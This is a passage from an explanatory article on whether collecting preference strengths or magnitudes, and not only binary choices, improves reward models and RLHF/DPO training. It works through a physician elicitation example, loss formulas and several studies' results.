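The last column shows each swing divided by the size of its range. This division is valid only if the tenth missed emergency is as bad as the first. It gives a trade-off that the physician can recognize, in which one missed emergency is as bad as ten unnecessary visits or 2,000 minutes of reading.

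Next comes a check in another format. Starting from the worst level of everything, the physician can have an update that certainly cuts unnecessary visits from 50 to 10, or one that eliminates missed emergencies with probability p and otherwise does nothing. If the swings are right and the physician is neutral about risk, the two are equally good when

p · 100 = 40,

so the indifference probability should be 0.4.

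The physician says 0.2. Taken at face value, this makes the second swing worth 20 instead of 40, and one missed emergency as bad as 20 unnecessary visits. Attitudes to risk can also cause a mismatch, but someone who dislikes gambling would ask for better odds than 0.4, and the physician accepted worse ones. More likely, the physician ignored the range and judged unnecessary visits in general instead of the 40 in the question.

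The developer shows the physician both answers, because averaging them would hide the conflict. The developer then asks whether a missed emergency is closer to 10 visits or to 20. The physician settles on 16, which corresponds to a swing of 25 and an indifference probability of 0.25. The two formats now agree only because the physician saw the conflict and resolved it, so their agreement is not evidence of reliability.

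A month later, the developer hides all the earlier answers and asks again. This time the swings are 100, 35 and 10, which imply that one missed emergency is as bad as about 11 visits. The indifference probability is 0.3, which implies about 13 visits. With the earlier figure of 16, the range is 11 to 16.

The developer keeps the range instead of choosing a number within it. Suppose a new version of the chatbot misses three fewer emergencies but causes 28 more unnecessary visits, or about nine for each additional emergency it catches. That is an improvement at every value in the range. Another version catches only two more emergencies for the same 28 visits, or 14 visits each. Whether that is an improvement depends on where the physician's value lies in the range, so the developer should ask more questions about this trade-off, or ask more physicians, before training on it. The true uncertainty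 is larger than the range, because the physician may have consistently pictured milder emergencies than the ones the chatbot will miss.

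## Training experiments that use magnitudes

Even reliable magnitudes don't affect an AI system unless the training loss uses them. The standard Bradley-Terry loss doesn't, because it treats slight and strong preferences the same.

### How a magnitude enters the loss

Let d be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other one, and let P(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice. The developer gives each preference a number m, here 1 for "slight" and 3 for "strong". The table shows how fast each loss falls as d grows. A larger positive number means that training pushes d up more strongly, and a negative number means that training lowers d.

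| Method | Loss | Slight, d = 1 | Strong, d = 1 | Slight, d = 3 | Strong, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the magnitude | −ln P(d) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Margin | −ln P(d − m) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Weight | −m · ln P(d) | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Regression | (d − m)² | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because developers set the overall step size separately for each loss.

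A margin makes training push for a larger gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 gets the same push as a gap of 0 would get without a margin. Giving a comparison a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it in the dataset three times. This prioritizes strong preferences but doesn't specify how large the gap should become. Regression does, because it treats the stated difference as a target and pulls the gap back down if it grows past that target.

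Regression is therefore also the most sensitive to wrong numbers. If a labeler types 50 instead of 5, the push at a gap of 1 rises from 8 to 98. The push from a margin never exceeds 1, which limits the damage from such a mistake but also gives margins of 30 and 300 almost the same effect until the gap is large.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that developers choose the values of m by intuition and have to tune them again whenever the rating levels change. It describes another method with the same problem. This method treats the strongest preference as a 95% chance that the preferred response is better and the weakest as a 65% chance. The reward gaps that best fit these probabilities are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 and ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.6, so by choosing the percentages, the developer has made the strongest preference worth almost five times the weakest.

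The paper's own method learns cutoffs from the data. With cutoffs of 0.5 and 2, for example, a gap of 1 would count as "slightly better" and a gap of 3 as "much better". On new data, the model's predictions were within one level of the labeler's rating about 85% of the time. This test is lenient, since a prediction of "better" counts as correct even if the labeler marked "slightly better" or "significantly better". The method also uses the same cutoffs for everyone, although one labeler may say "much better" where another would say "slightly better".

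### Margins and weights in practice

Meta used margins to train the reward models for Llama 2 and reported that they improved accuracy, especially on pairs where one response was clearly better. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 a year later because the benefit had shrunk as the dataset grew.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Nvidia, 2024) compared the losses on one dataset. It tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The plain loss and the margin both reached 91.5%, and the weight reached 92.7%. Regression on ratings of single responses did about as well, at 93.0%. Continuing to train that regression model on comparisons gave 92.7% with the plain loss, 93.0% with the margin and 93.7% with the weight. So adding comparisons improved the score only when the loss weighted them by strength. But these differences are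 about one percentage point, and RewardBench tests only whether the scores are in the right order.

Later experiments mostly use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines the reward of a response as

β · ln(its probability now / its probability before training),

where β is a setting the developer chooses. With β = 0.1, a gap of 1 requires the preferred response to become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the other one. That is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a long response is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of words.

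*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* adds margins to DPO, using the strength labels in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset. The table shows how often each trained model beat one trained with plain DPO on 800 prompts. All the models started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and a reward model judged the responses.

| Training method | Uses strength labels? | Wins against plain DPO |
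|---|---|---|
| Margins | Yes | 54.8% |
| Margins, with rewards divided by response length | Yes | 56.6% |
| SimPO, an existing method that also adjusts for length | No | 58.9% |
| Margins, adjustment for length and a learned scale for each prompt | Yes | 65.3% |

The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the first three methods are hard to tell apart. In a smaller model, margins alone won only 50.6%. The large gain came with the learned scale q, which changes the loss to −ln P((d − m) / q). The scale tends to be larger where the gaps in earlier training runs fell short of the stated margins, which makes the penalty for missing the margin milder. Fitting q also requires the strength labels, so the labels may well have helped, but apparently not in the simple form that Llama 2 used. It also takes five extra training runs.

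### Training on willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum collected new data for regression. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgments about pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They picked the better response and stated their willingness to pay for it. They said informally that this took 6 to 10% longer per item than only picking the better response.

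Some of the numbers look sensible. One labeler's answer was equivalent to valuing an explanation of data structures 6.34 above a response that consisted only of a spreadsheet error. Another's was equivalent to valuing the more formal of two accurate definitions of "nuclear family" 0.13 above the other. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, but this test favors the model trained on amounts because it was trained to minimize squared error on the same scale.

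In the first of three training experiments, labelers judged two models that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better response to each prompt, said how much they were willing to pay, and then said which model they preferred overall. The researchers checked whether training on the choices or on the amounts would favor the model the labelers preferred.

| Training data | Favored the preferred model, all 401 cases | Same, in the 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
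|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Choices | 83.3% | 33.3% |

The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100 because both methods counted as right when a labeler was indifferent between the models. The excess implies that labelers were indifferent in 12 of the 48 cases. In the other 36, willingness to pay was right 32 times and choices four times.

This is the most direct evidence that stated magnitudes help choose between models. But the same people gave both the amounts and the overall verdict, so someone who remembered their three amounts and added them up would produce this result even if the amounts didn't reflect their real values. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may exaggerate the advantage.

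The second experiment used simulated labels. A reward model served as the true standard and gave either exact differences in reward or only the order. Training on the differences raised the average reward 50% more than training on the order, and it did better after 2,000 steps than training on the order did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that magnitudes would be worth collecting even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many of them as order-only labels. But the step counts suggest a ratio closer to one-seventh, and the experiment assumes labelers who never make a mistake.

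The third experiment trained Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, on the real judgments. The table shows how often the trained models gave the higher reward to the preferred response in a new pair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
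| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The model trained on willingness to pay got more important pairs right than the model trained on choices, but not more pairs overall. This would be expected if training on the amounts led the model to give up some style for substance. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the model trained on willingness to pay had a win rate of 5.9%, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on choices.

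But both models were barely better than a coin toss overall, and worse than a coin toss on differences of substance. The style figures could come from very few pairs, since 5 and 6 right out of 9 would give exactly those percentages. The results also depend heavily on β. With β = 0.01, the model trained on willingness to pay got 65% of all pairs right and the one trained on choices got 50%. With β = 0.25, both got only 34%. Magnitudes did at least as well at every setting, but a method that can score 34% on a two-way choice isn't working properly. One possible reason is that regression trains the model toward a gap of fixed size, while β determines how far the model has to change to produce it. A gap of 1 requires a relative change by a factor of e⁴ (about 55) at β = 0.25 and e¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.01.

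The labels also have limitations. No money changed hands, so labelers could have overstated the amounts. If everyone overstated every amount by the same factor, the trade-offs would be unaffected, but overstating only the small improvements would distort them. Pooling the amounts still assumes that all five labelers see equally large differences in value. Only one person labeled each training item, and on a small shared set the labelers' answers matched about 67% of the time. The researchers paid bonuses for matching, which may have encouraged labelers to guess what the others would say. They reported no retest, so it is unknown whether labelers would enter the same amounts a week later.

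### Learning from order instead of size

Since stated amounts may be unreliable, Kaufmann and colleagues try to infer the strength of a preference from other evidence, such as response times. People tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better. But a slow reader may take longer over an easy choice than a fast reader over a hard one, so their method, ResponseRank, compares response times only within a group, such as the choices of one labeler. It uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't need to assume that an answer given twice as fast reflects a preference twice as strong.

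If one labeler's fastest choice has a gap of d₁ and the next fastest has a gap of d₂, training maximizes

e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1).

The first factor is large if the fastest choice has the largest gap. The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. This pushes both real gaps above zero. For gaps of 1.7 and 0.5, the product is 0.42. If the model swapped the two gaps, it would be 0.17. With one choice in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability.

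In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the ordinary method using 61 to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot responses, with four judgments per pair. They trained each version 30 times and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark above.

| Evidence of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with the ordinary loss |
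|---|---|
| Response time | Poor |
| Labeler's own statement ("slight" or "clear") | +0.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Agreement among the four labelers | +3.0 points |

Response time may have failed because labelers were also answering other questions about each pair, so the recorded time included more than making the choice. The stated strengths had only two levels, and most labelers used one more often than the other, which left few choices to rank against each other.

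Training using agreement matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, but measuring agreement requires several judgments per pair. At four judgments each, 70 pairs take 280 judgments, enough to judge 280 different pairs once. Agreement can also be high when the difference is trivial, a weakness it shares with choice frequencies.

Ratings of single outcomes can be used in a similar way. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, have people rate clips of a simulated robot, for example as "bad", "neutral" or "good". An older method assigns each rating a range of total reward, such as 0 to 0.33 for "bad", and pulls all the "bad" clips towards the middle of that range. The new method, R4, takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by the reward the model predicts, and penalizes the squared difference between rank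 and rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is

((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 0.67.

In four of six tasks, robots trained with R4 on error-free simulated ratings ended with significantly higher scores than those trained with the older method or with three comparison-based methods. The researchers allowed as many comparisons as ratings, so a person giving comparisons would have watched twice as many clips.

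In a study with eight people, each participant gave 100 ratings on one or both of two tasks and chose how many levels to use. Their scales had 4 to 12 levels, and they often rated clips with similar true scores differently. R4 still did significantly better than the older rating method on both tasks, and almost as well as it did with simulated ratings. Participants rated their workload 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study had no group that gave comparisons, so it doesn't show that ratings from real people train better robots than comparisons would.

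R4 and ResponseRank both discard the size of the number and keep its order. ResponseRank ranks differences, and a theorem by Suppes and Winet shows that such a ranking can in principle reveal magnitudes. R4 instead ranks outcomes, so a clip rated "good" must score above one rated "neutral", but the loss doesn't depend on the size of the gap between their scores.

### Predicting what a score is worth

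Training pushes up a proxy, such as a reward model's score, in the hope that quality as people judge it will rise too. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate the improvement in advance from a few hundred items that several people have rated. They model optimization as giving more weight to items with high proxy scores, and measure its strength by the KL divergence K, which is 0 when nothing has changed. For small K,

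gain in human ratings ≈ A · √K + B · K,

A = √2 · (correlation between proxy and human ratings) · (standard deviation of the human ratings).

B describes how the gain curves. It is negative if the gain starts to level off, for instance because the items with the highest scores are not much better than those with fairly high scores.

The main test used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries. Five crowd workers and three experts rated the summaries for four qualities on a five-point scale. One person's ratings served as the proxy, and the average of the other raters' scores served as the human judgment. For crowd ratings of coherence, A averaged 0.647 and B −0.091. At K = 0.10, the formula gives 0.647 · 0.316 − 0.091 · 0.10, or about 0.20 points. For expert ratings of consistency (whether a summary fits the facts of its source), A was 1.221 and B −0.812, which gives 0.30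 points. Without the B term, the forecast would have been 0.39 points.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the summaries and predicted the gain on the rest. At K = 0.10, the gain averaged 0.215 points and the prediction error averaged 0.017. A forecast based only on the reliability of the ratings was off by 0.088. When GPT-4o's scores were the proxy, the reliability-based forecast was off by 0.151, more than twice the error from predicting no gain. That forecast uses only how widely the scores and ratings vary, so it can't show when a score is consistent but measures the wrong thing.

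The researchers also report how reliable a single rating is, using intraclass correlations that count a difference in strictness between raters as disagreement. The "repeated" ratings of a summary come from different people who each rated it once, so the correlations measure agreement between raters, not test-retest reliability.

| Quality | Crowd workers | Experts | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
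| Coherence | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Consistency | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Fluency | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Experts agreed much more than crowd workers about consistency and fluency, but no more about relevance, so a developer could waste money by hiring experts for every criterion. More worryingly, although each group agreed moderately well within itself, agreement fell by half or more when the researchers pooled the two groups (last column). Crowd workers and experts must therefore have been judging the summaries quite differently. Collecting more crowd ratings would give a more precise estimate of the crowd's opinion, but not of the experts' opinion.

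Rating 300 items a second time takes only 300 extra judgments, and on SummEval a second expert rating cut the average error in B from 0.062 to 0.043. But the forecasts cover only gentle optimization. Picking the better-scoring of two random outputs corresponds to K = 0.19, which is already beyond the range that Choi and colleagues checked. When they trained a language model with DPO within that range, using a second reward model in place of human judges, the gain was about half what the same K would give in the idealized case. They leave pairwise preferences, which most developers collect, to future work.

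### Collecting more comparisons instead

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit into statistical models of choice. The standard loss uses only the order of preference, so labelers don't have to agree on a unit. Several of the results above support using comparisons. Meta found margins less useful as its data grew, Nvidia's weights improved results by about a point, and the preference strengths that labelers stated in MultiPref made no significant difference.

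Leaving out magnitudes saves little time, though, if the labeler only has to add a number. If that takes 10% more time per item, 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgments take as long as 27,500 choices. More choices also can't settle trade-offs between prompts, as Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows. Most of the tests that make magnitudes look unhelpful count every pair equally. Suppose a test has 10 medical pairs worth 100 points each and 90 style pairs worth 1 point each. A reward model that gets every style pair right and every medical pair wrong has an accuracy of 90%, but it captures only 90 of the 1,090 points of value, or 8%.

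Developers could also spend the money on a different ordinal question, showing labelers two improvements and asking which is larger. ResponseRank could use these answers directly in its loss instead of estimating them from response times.

None of these studies compares the methods using equal labeling time. A fair test would give three groups of labelers the same amount of time, say 300 hours each. The first group would make binary choices, and at one minute per choice could make 18,000. The second would give ordinary ratings. The third would give magnitudes using a structured procedure with clear definitions, reference values and a check for contradictions. At five minutes per item, it would produce 3,600 magnitudes. The developer would train the same model on each dataset several times and see whether the 3,600 careful magnitudes worked at least as well as the 18,000 choices.

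The developer would also have to judge the trained models without favoring one of the formats. Scoring them with the third group's magnitudes would favor the third model, and counting wins on single prompts would favor the first. New participants could choose between whole models based on their responses to small sets of prompts, as in Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment, while experts count the dangerous errors. If each group answered a few hundred of its own questions again two weeks later, the developer could see whether the format with the most repeatable answers also produced the best model.
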